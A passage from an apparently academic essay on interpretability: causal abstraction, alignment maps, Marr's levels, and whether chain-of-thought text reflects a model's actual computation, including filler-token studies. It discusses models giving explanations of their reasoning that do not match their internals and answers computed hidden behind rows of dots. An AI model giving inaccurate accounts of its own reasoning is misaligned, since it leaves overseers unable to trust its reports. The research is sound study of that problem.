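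*H*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *H*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *H*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *H*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are both 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one of them is 1 if the inputs differ. Together they represent *B*₁, which is 1 when the two units are equal. Neither unit is enough alone, since *H*₁, for example, is 0 both for equal inputs and for a 0 followed by a 1. In the same way, *H*₃ and *H*₄ together represent *B*₂.

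Write *p* for *H*₁ + *H*₂ and *q* for *H*₃ + *H*₄. Each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The rest of the network computes

output = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99 × (*p* + *q*)).

The output is 0 if both pairs match or both differ, and 0.01 if only one pair matches. An output of 0 therefore stands for *C* = 1. (The paper's weight matrix has 0.99 without the minus sign, which would wrongly make the output 1.98 when both pairs differ.) The units in the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

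We can test the map by running the network on 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0.01 and the answer is no. If we then replace *H*₁ and *H*₂ with their values from a run that starts with 0, 1, both *p* and *q* become 1, the output is 0, and the answer is yes. The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets *B*₁ to 0. *B*₂ is already 0, so *C* = 1. The network and the algorithm agree here and on every other swap of this type.

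The neurons of trained networks rarely divide into groups this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on a version of this task and could not match groups of neurons to *B*₁ and *B*₂. The researchers found a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means measuring them along new axes that combine neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a one-to-one translation of the network's variables before grouping them.

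It is hard to decide how much freedom to allow when translating a circuit into an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal variables. *D*₁ records whether the first pair of inputs matches, and *D*₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four inputs. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but one can work it out, because *B*₂ is 1 exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂. A one-to-one translation thus turns this circuit into the three-gate algorithm. But setting *B*₁ to 1 requires fixing *D*₁ at 1 and also giving *D*₂ a new rule that compares only the second pair. That amounts to rebuilding part of the circuit, and many people would deny that the original circuit used the three-gate algorithm at all.

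### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the translation can be any one-to-one function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts, even if the list never ends.
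- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail because some models cannot output certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

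To illustrate the proof, suppose someone wants to show that a network adds 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method. Each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, so one can always work out the carried digit from them, even if the network never uses it. A single number with unlimited decimal places can encode which sum the network received. The map therefore rewrites a layer's activations as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole input. One of these numbers stands for the carried digit, decoding to 1 for 36 + 59 and to 0 for 42 + 17.

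Swapping that number for the one from 42 + 17 gives a combination that no input produces, since one number encodes 42 + 17 and the others encode 36 + 59. Continuing the run requires converting the list back into activations, and whoever builds the map can choose which activations this combination becomes. The schoolbook method without the carry gives 85, so they choose activations from which the network outputs 85. The third assumption guarantees that some exist, and there are infinitely many. They do the same for every other combination, and the network then agrees with the schoolbook method under every swap.

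The agreement comes from the map, because the person who builds it has to work out what the algorithm would answer. The same construction would work equally well for a method that adds the tens first, or for the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. If maps like this count, Claude's claim that it carried the 1 is true of any network that adds correctly and meets the assumptions, and so is a claim to have used any other correct method that fits.

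This brings back the Model Assumption, that two models with the same predictions share a reasoning process. A network that uses the Clock algorithm would also count as running the Pizza algorithm, and vice versa. Putnam had reached a similar result for automata with inputs and outputs, that any object with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

### Maps that people can actually find

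The proof shows that suitable maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on real networks. The most restricted kind matched variables to individual neurons. The next was linear and rotated the activations. The most flexible was non-linear and used small neural networks that can convert activations into a new list of numbers and back without losing information.

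The first experiments used small networks trained on the task with two pairs, and tested three algorithms against them. For two of the algorithms, the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. They also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

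The third algorithm stores the first object until the end. Even non-linear maps stayed at about 50% for this algorithm, which is chance. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, so the maps were probably too small to fit the full set. This was the only algorithm for which such maps could not be learned, although Geiger and colleagues cite the work as if that were true in general.

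Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. In models with random weights, which cannot do the task, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network already gives the right answers.

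The results also changed during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with its performance. So a powerful map will fit at any stage, but how simple a map can be and still fit seems to depend on what the network has learned.

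### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem does not apply if only linear maps count, and there is an independent reason for this restriction. A neuron begins by adding up its weighted inputs, so it can pick up a value stored along a direction in a single step. If a linear map finds a variable, later neurons could plausibly use it.

Sutter and colleagues used a logical formula that can be computed in two ways, since "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" always has the same value as "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)". They trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the longer version in particular neurons, and another to do the same for the shorter version. Linear maps matched each network perfectly with the algorithm it had learned, but scored only about 75% and 65% with the other one. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly with both. Only the linear maps revealed the difference that the researchers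 had built into the networks.

This was an easy case, because the training had placed the results in individual neurons. Other networks store information in ways that a linear map misses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the vector, so two symbols could share the same line. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear map. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found isn't a clear exception, because each of its circles lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out.

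Linear maps are not a complete safeguard either. The dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network was linear. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task.

Although the network determines whether a linear map works, the rule that only linear maps count is an assumption about how networks store information. If a network stores a variable differently, someone who applies the rule will wrongly conclude that the variable isn't there.

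### Penalising complicated maps

Another option is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. This fits the intuition that a map has gone wrong if it contains the algorithm itself, but it is unclear how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn the property itself. They proposed controls for memorisation and scores based on the length of a probe's description, but never agreed on an answer.

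One reason is that the measure involves a choice. The standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Choi (2026) notes in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that this length is fixed only up to a constant that depends on the machine running the program. If two maps have similar lengths, switching machines could change which one is shorter. The network also doesn't determine how much extra accuracy should justify a longer map.

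Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that behaves exactly like the three-gate algorithm, except that it treats one differing pair as a match. An algorithm with an exception for this pair fits the network perfectly. But someone who always picks the perfect fit can never say that the network made a mistake in an intermediate step, since it would be correctly following a strange algorithm. Someone who accepts the simpler three-gate algorithm can say that the network answered wrongly because it misjudged the pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions may also predict more.

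Large differences in complexity do not depend on these choices. Choi distinguishes systems whose description grows with the number of outputs they can produce from systems whose description stays the same size. The same distinction applies to alignment maps. A rotation of a layer takes the same number of parameters however many sums one tests. A map that specifies an answer for each combination of sums grows with the number of combinations, and the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 already give 100 million ordered pairs. Changing the machine adds a constant to both lengths, but the second still grows. So a complexity penalty depends on convention in close cases, but it can still expose a map that works by storing answers.

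### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that an unrestricted map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map allows complete control over the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. They think good explanations help people predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

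Suppose a child can solve the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to solve the task with arrows. A child who fails was using a narrower method. Geiger and colleagues cite a study that used only linear maps and found that locating such variables inside language models helped predict whether the models would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price falls in a certain range when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

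Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their most striking result. In the main experiment, the test sentences did not appear in the maps' training data, but the names in them did. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the fully trained model, non-linear maps stayed perfect and linear maps scored reasonably well. This is strong evidence that the perfect score on the random model depended on what the map had learned about particular names. Whether a map works on new inputs is an objective fact, even though people choose which inputs to test.

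Testing on new inputs does not always distinguish rival algorithms, though. In the experiment with the logical formula, the non-linear maps scored almost perfectly with both algorithms on inputs not used in training. The experiment with new names tested only one algorithm, so it does not show whether harder tests would have ruled out a wrong algorithm.

There is also a mismatch with faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues concede that, to explain a single fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more one could demand than the control an unrestricted map provides. Explaining how Claude reached 95 is close to that case.

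Another check is whether a swap produces activations that also occur in ordinary runs. In the XNOR example, the swap produced hidden values of 0, 1, 1, 0, which the network also produces when its input is 0, 1, 1, 0. In Sutter and colleagues' proof, every swap that creates a new combination sends the network to activations that no ordinary run produces. Like Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways, the maps get the predicted answer from states that play no part when the network works normally.

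A rule against such states would exclude the maps in the proof without limiting their form, but it would be too strict. Since 6 + 9 always produces a carry, even a network that really used the schoolbook method would never reach a state with those digits and no carry on its own, but replacing the carried 1 with a 0 would create one. Neither high interchange accuracy for the schoolbook method nor unusual states produced by the swaps would therefore settle whether Claude carried the 1. A better test would look for the carried digit with a map too small to store the sums, then check whether swapping the digit has the predicted effect on sums not used to train the map.

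## Can an explanation be true at one level of description and false at another?

Whether an explanation is faithful may depend on the level at which it describes the network. A test for a carried digit matters only if "it carried the 1" describes the steps between question and answer. Someone who means by the phrase only that Claude added the two numbers would be right whatever the test found.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's demand

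The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. It uses metal wheels or transistors to work on decimal digits from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds 9. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm without wheels or transistors, and a machine that works in binary can compute the same totals by a different algorithm.

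Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They place the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the implementation level, where we already know essentially everything. We lack an account of the other two levels.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that psychology needed explanations at the algorithmic level. He called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same steps. He thought only a strongly equivalent program could explain how people think. Matching answers cannot establish strong equivalence, so he looked to other evidence, such as response times. If a program needs extra steps for sums with a carry, people who add in the same way should take longer over those sums.

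A network goes through the same layers for 36 + 59 as for 42 + 17, so response times can't show whether a forward pass involved a carry. Researchers have to compare intermediate states instead. Pylyshyn's standard also depends on what counts as a single step, so he required the program and the person to use the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. These operations are hard to identify in a trained network. Its designers chose the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but "find the last digit" is not a built-in operation of either.

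### Four accounts of 36 + 59

The table judges four accounts of Claude's sum at each of Marr's levels. "No claim" means that the account leaves that level open.

| Account | What it computes | Which steps it takes | Which parts do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It adds" | True | No claim | No claim |
| "It carries the 1" | True by implication | False, on the evidence from tracing | No claim |
| "It estimates the size and works out the last digit" | True by implication | Approximately true | No claim |
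| "It multiplies these matrices" | No claim | No claim | True but incomplete |

The matrix account is incomplete because the network also applies non-linear functions between the multiplications. One could add these and write out every number in the forward pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

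The explanation "it carries the 1" correctly implies that Claude adds, but it is false at the level of how Claude adds. This doesn't make it half true. If a burglar came in through the door, "he came in through the window" is false, even though it correctly implies that there was a burglar.

A sentence can also mean different things at different levels of description. "Claude combined the 6 and the 9 in one step" is a fair description of the graph of features, where a single feature represents that combination. It is probably false of the neurons, because one feature can stand in for the joint output of many. Whether the sentence is true depends on what the speaker counted as a step.

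### Leaving things out and distorting them

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness so that a chain of thought can be faithful without describing every activation, because they require only a correct causal abstraction. Their four conditions are causal relevance (each step matters), causal dependence (the answer comes from the steps), completeness (no critical cause is missing) and soundness (the reasoning is correct). They illustrate causal dependence with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. If someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the answer comes from the hint rather than the written steps.

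The account of Claude's sum in terms of size and last digit does reasonably well on relevance, dependence and completeness. The account in terms of carrying fails on relevance and completeness, because the tracing showed no carried 1 and the account omits the estimate. But it does better on soundness, because the schoolbook method always gives the right answer, whereas an estimate that is too far off would lead to the wrong one. Soundness is a good thing to want from a model, but it doesn't belong in a definition of faithfulness, because here it favours the false account over the true one.

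An explanation can also distort a model, not just omit details. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods that explain a complicated model by building a simpler one. One such method, LIME, fits a linear equation to the model's behaviour around a particular decision and uses it to identify the factors that mattered most. Critics object that this is a rationalisation, because the equation works nothing like the original model and sometimes predicts a different decision. Fleisher replies that the equation is like an idealised model in science, which misrepresents its target but still helps people understand it. He concludes that adequate understanding requires neither a perfect match in predictions nor a similar algorithm.

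This is compatible with Pylyshyn's demand, although it looks like a rejection of it. Someone who uses LIME to find out which factors mattered makes no claim about the order of the model's steps. If they also said that the network itself adds up weighted factors as the equation does, they would be making a claim about its algorithm, and the critics would be right.

Idealisation also has limits. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two simplifications. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they never interact. This is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, which physicists can check by adding correction terms that contribute less and less. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists need a different law. The second simplification is from the Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that deposits from roads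 spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

Sullivan explains the difference with the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that an idealisation may distort only factors that make no difference to what is being explained. By this rule, "Claude estimated that the sum was in the nineties" is a good idealisation of the estimate near 92, because the answer doesn't depend on the estimate's exact value. The carried 1 adds a cause the tracing didn't find instead of simplifying one it did, so it isn't an idealisation.

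Fleisher argues that methods like LIME follow Strevens's rule, while Sullivan finds that the leading methods of this kind often don't. Their disagreement is partly empirical, because one can test whether a distorted factor makes a difference.

### The hope of finding a network's true parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new data well contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own, so matching the output alone is not enough. They also claim that each network has only one ur-explanation.

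Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of science, that its theories must be at least roughly true because their successful predictions would otherwise be a miracle. Networks also predict successfully, so they conclude that networks' internal structure captures something real. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and still holds under interventions, they argue, its being far from the ur-explanation would be a miracle.

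This is a decent argument that there is structure to find, but it gives no reason to think only one description captures it. A neuron can implement a heuristic by reading from a helix, and a description in terms of either the heuristic or the helix can predict what the neuron does. The definition also gives a perfect score to the straightforward explanation that reproduces every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by treating explanatory faithfulness as a property of the algorithmic level, so their standard already depends on a choice of level.

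Others share their hope. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves that describes much of the field as a search for "the true, disentangled features". They also cite Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 of "carving neural networks at their joints". The metaphor comes from Plato, who compared good classification to good butchery.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more accurate, gives this hope some support. If separately trained networks kept learning the same features, those features would be unlikely to be artefacts of a researcher's tools. But networks could share concepts and still use different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, though both represent numbers on circles. Sharing concepts also doesn't settle how finely to divide those concepts.

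Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several models suited to different aims. Biologists, for example, study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. They can explain a neuron's firing as a simple event or as the result of ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters more depends largely on the researcher's aims.

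Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, reach a similar view from the cost of detail. The most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which nobody could take in. They adopt a proposal by Anders Søgaard to choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum:

cost = *a* × mismatch with the model + *b* × size of the explanation.

The weights *a* and *b* depend on the reader. A researcher debugging a model needs detail, so *a* should be large, while someone deciding whether to trust one prediction usually needs a short explanation, so *b* should be large.

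The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. They think this choice depends on the interpreter's purposes. The camps still disagree about whether something in the network itself makes some choices better than others, as a fully realist view would require.

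As the dispute over dormant pathways showed, pluralism also needs a condition that separates truth from usefulness, because being useful for some purpose doesn't make a description true.

### Faithful in what respect?

One can combine these proposals in a single schema. It is a reconstruction, and none of these researchers states it in this form:

An explanation is faithful to a network at a given level of description if some map from an allowed class matches the network to the algorithm the explanation describes at that level, with error within a set tolerance over a specified range of inputs.

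The level determines which intermediate values the algorithm contains. The range includes the inputs and interventions for which the match must hold. The class of maps limits how activations can be matched to steps. The error is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm disagree.

The explanation "it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1" can be true of a network at the computational level and false at the algorithmic level. At the computational level, the explanation is tested as an algorithm with only two inputs and an output, so it counts as true for any network that adds correctly. At the algorithmic level, the algorithm also includes a carried digit, so the explanation counts as true only if some part of the network behaves like that digit.

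The explanation "it adds" can be faithful over one range of inputs and false over another. Imagine a network that adds the units and the tens separately and always drops the carry. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 5,500 need no carry from the units, and on these the network's answers match those of the schoolbook method. On the other 4,500 its answers are 10 too low, so it gives 85 for 36 + 59.

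Whether the carrying account is faithful depends on which maps are allowed. If any one-to-one map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the account is faithful to every network that adds correctly and meets their assumptions. If only small linear maps are allowed, and they have to work on sums they weren't trained on, the account would probably fail for Claude, though nobody has published that test.

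Whether "it adds" is a faithful explanation of a model depends on how much error we tolerate. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of 10,000 sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%. If we tolerate wrong answers on up to 5% of sums, "it adds" is faithful to Llama but not to GPT-J. With a tolerance of 20%, it is faithful to both, and with 1%, to neither.

Faithfulness is relative in this sense, but it is still a matter of fact. A train passenger may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and both are facts. Once someone has fixed the level, range, maps and tolerance, the network determines whether an explanation is faithful. If two rival explanations both pass, one can widen the range or reduce the tolerance to see whether only one still passes.

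Under the schema, an explanation can therefore be correct even if the network has no single reasoning process. A network may have a correct description at each of several levels, and an explanation has to match the one at its own level.

### Choosing the level afterwards

Someone who wants to defend an explanation can exploit this freedom. If tracing finds no carried 1, a defender of Claude's account might say it was meant to convey only that Claude added the numbers. If the account failed at that level too, the defender could narrow the range of sums or raise the tolerance. With enough freedom to make such changes, almost any account would pass.

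Sullivan cites research on "fairwashing", in which someone picks an explanation that makes a biased model look fair. An analyst looking for a convenient explanation could choose among Mahale's 7,561 acceptable circuits without making anything up.

One reply is to fix the settings in advance, according to the explanation's purpose. Joshi and colleagues recommend something close to this, asking researchers to state what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions bear on it, and which hypotheses their evidence could not distinguish. If researchers change some activations and a model starts refusing requests, Joshi and colleagues would let them claim that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Committing to the narrower claim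 beforehand prevents researchers from quietly expanding it later or shrinking it if the result is disappointing.

Another reply is to infer the level from the explanation's wording. Claude's account gives steps in order, including an intermediate value, the carried 1, so a reader who takes it at face value will form beliefs about the steps Claude used. The researchers had also asked Claude how it got the answer, which is a question about steps. Schuster and Boge quote the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, and that the context determines what someone is asking for. On either reply, the carrying account belongs at the algorithmic level, where it is false.

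The two replies can lead to different verdicts. A short text might truthfully state that a model based its diagnosis on an X-ray, while the doctor needs to know whether the model was relying on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. The claim is true at the text's level of description but isn't enough for the doctor's purpose. I think both replies are needed, with the text determining what has to be true for it to be faithful and the purpose determining whether a faithful text at that level is good enough.

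Some explanations are too vague to show which level they describe. "I added them" could mean only that the model computed the sum, or also that it used the schoolbook method, and readers will interpret it differently. One can ask the model to be more specific, or judge the explanation by what most readers would infer. Neither solution is perfect, but human testimony can be vague in the same way.

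### What the chosen level leaves out

An explanation can be faithful at its own level of description and still miss something important at a lower level. Suppose a network adds correctly unless the first number is 36, in which case its answer is 10 too high. It is wrong on 100 of the 10,000 possible sums, or 1%. With a tolerance of 1%, "it adds" is faithful, but a shop that used the network would overcharge every customer whose bill starts with a £36 item.

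Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, and explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The explanation may help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it could also hide systematic errors that would show up only in the model's computation.

Measuring error differently would help. An average over all sums hides the problem with 36, while the highest error for any first number would reveal it. The choice of precision measure therefore matters, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, and this is why they expect guarantees about critical systems to require more detailed explanations. Where the possible harm is known, one can also choose a range that covers it, for example by testing each price the shop charges.

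This works less well for dangers that nobody has thought of. Testing for the effect of 36 is easy once someone suspects it, but there are many possible triggers, and a large model's inputs can't be listed the way sums can. The schema can't solve this problem, but it does make clear that "faithful" gives no assurance about untested ranges and levels, which people can easily forget when the word appears without qualification.

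### Levels that leak

Marr's levels suggest that one can study an algorithm without knowing how a system implements it. In trained networks, the two are not fully separate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the account in terms of size and last digit suggested 92, but Claude answered 91. Explaining the difference requires looking at what the remaining features contribute, not just at their labels.

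Implementation details, such as whether a model reads 36 as one token or two, also limit which algorithms a network can use. The algorithmic level isn't a single level, since one can describe GPT-J's arithmetic in terms of heuristics or the helix it uses to represent numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry that researchers may be unable to turn correct low-level explanations into high-level ones. They compare this to physics, where it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws that govern particles.

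These are good objections to the idea that a network has exactly three separate levels, but the schema requires only a description at some grain whose predictions hold within the tolerance over the range. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure and fails it at high pressure, and physicists could still describe gases in terms of pressure and volume after they discovered this. The answer of 91 is a similar failure of the labels for Claude's last-digit pathway, and it shows how far one can trust them.

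If leaks are so common that every high-level description fails almost everywhere, then the trace of the forward pass would be the only faithful account, and any written explanation short enough to read would be false. The experiments on addition don't support this view, because people could predict much of what happened from a few simple labels. But addition is a small, regular task, and nobody has traced a model's answer to a difficult legal or medical question in the same detail.

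## Does writing the reasoning down create a single process?

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, unlike the explanation Claude gave after adding 36 and 59. If a model needs the written tokens to reach its answer, they are part of the computation, and the text might supply the single sequence of steps that one forward pass lacks.

### A whiteboard and a ten-second memory

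*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They can still solve long problems by writing down intermediate results. But the board won't show the mental arithmetic they do between words, and it may contain abbreviations only they understand.

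Each forward pass of a language model starts from the text so far and adds one token. Software usually stores the activations from earlier positions to save time, but it could recompute them exactly from the text, so they carry no extra information. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text the state of the process, meaning the information that the next step needs. Unlike a log, a state doesn't have to record how the process reached it.

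They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), which come up in counting problems. A program can compute each number by multiplying the list so far with itself in reverse order and adding the results:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but its output doesn't show the multiplications. Another program could print the same list and compute 42 as 14 × 18 ÷ 6. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that prints only some of the numbers and recomputes the missing ones each time. Another program they imagine adds 10 to everything it prints and subtracts 10 from everything it reads.

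The same gap exists in real chains of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model added 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It wrote the sums of neighbouring pairs, 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then the total, 492. The text doesn't show how the model got 181 from 95 and 86. If it adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, it computed each pair's sum through parallel pathways. The text also puts the pair sums in an order that the problem doesn't require, since none depends on another.

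### Problems too long for one forward pass

For some problems, a model has to write something down. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and you get a list of a thousand swaps. The obvious method is to follow the ball from swap to swap, and each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can follow only a limited number of swaps this way in one forward pass.

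*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises theoretical work on this limit. Without intermediate text, transformers can solve only problems that divide into many calculations done at the same time. They therefore can't combine a long series of rearrangements, as with the cups, provided that a conjecture most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved is true. A long enough chain of thought removes the limit, because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap.

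If the list is long enough, the text must therefore contain some intermediate results, though not necessarily all of them, because a model with enough layers could handle several swaps per token. The theory also doesn't require the model to write these results in a form that people can read.

### Do models use the steps they write?

Most questions people ask a model need far fewer steps than a thousand swaps, so it takes experiments to find out whether the model uses the steps it writes. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked for an answer. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. It also raised the model's accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%, whereas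 on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without it.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Here the model used the false number with its ordinary meaning, unlike the imagined program that adds 10 to everything. Accuracy also stayed about the same when another model reworded the chains, which suggests that the original wording did not contain a private code.

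Larger models relied on the text less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of reasoning more often than a model with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently know a model's internal reasoning. Their tests show whether the text influenced the answer, but not whether it described the computation.

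A newer version of the test links this influence to task difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In Gemma-2-9B, this produced a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. They conclude that the written steps matter to the answer when a task is hard for the model, but not when it is easy.

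The maths problems were corrupted with altered numbers and the other sets with false claims in words. To check whether this difference explained the result, Jia and Mu added false claims to the maths problems, which led to errors in only 6.5% of cases. When they altered numbers in a difficult arithmetic task, the error rate was 64.5%. Their automatic labels were less reliable on the hardest set, where human annotators found errors from corrupted steps in 24% of a random sample and the labels gave 44%. But the order of the three sets stayed the same.

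Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for reasoning followed wrong steps much less often, at most 16.8% of the time on any set. Jia and Mu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to today's leading models.

Calling the written reasoning "decorative" overstates these results. If a model reaches the right answer despite a corrupted step, it may still have used the original step to reach its original answer. The question was still in the input, so the model could have worked out the step again, much as GPT-2's backup heads took over when researchers removed the name movers. A wrong answer is better evidence, because a model that follows a false step to a false conclusion must be using the text.

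### Answers worked out behind a row of dots

If a model writes only dots before its answer, the dots contain no reasoning steps, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a transformer could use such filler tokens on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of items such as 05, 75, 22 and 13 and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in each digit, which counts as zero. On lists of 12 items, a small transformer got 100% right with dots as filler and 66%, close to guessing, without them. The problem suits dots because the model can add many pairs at once, one at each dot, and then look for a third item to complete each pair.

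The model learned this only after training on a mixture of dots and written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. When the steps in the written solutions depended on earlier results, the skill didn't transfer to dots. Dots can't replace written steps on problems like the cups, because a dot doesn't write down a result for later steps to use. Pfau and colleagues explain that filler tokens don't raise a transformer's theoretical limit above that of a single forward pass, though they seem to let it solve more problems within that limit.

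Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots gave their 2023 model no advantage. Some later models do benefit, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, to solve small systems of equations without written steps. Adding filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, the gain was smaller, from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek V3.

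They then examined the activations at the dots with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens that applies the network's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers. On the atomic number questions, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

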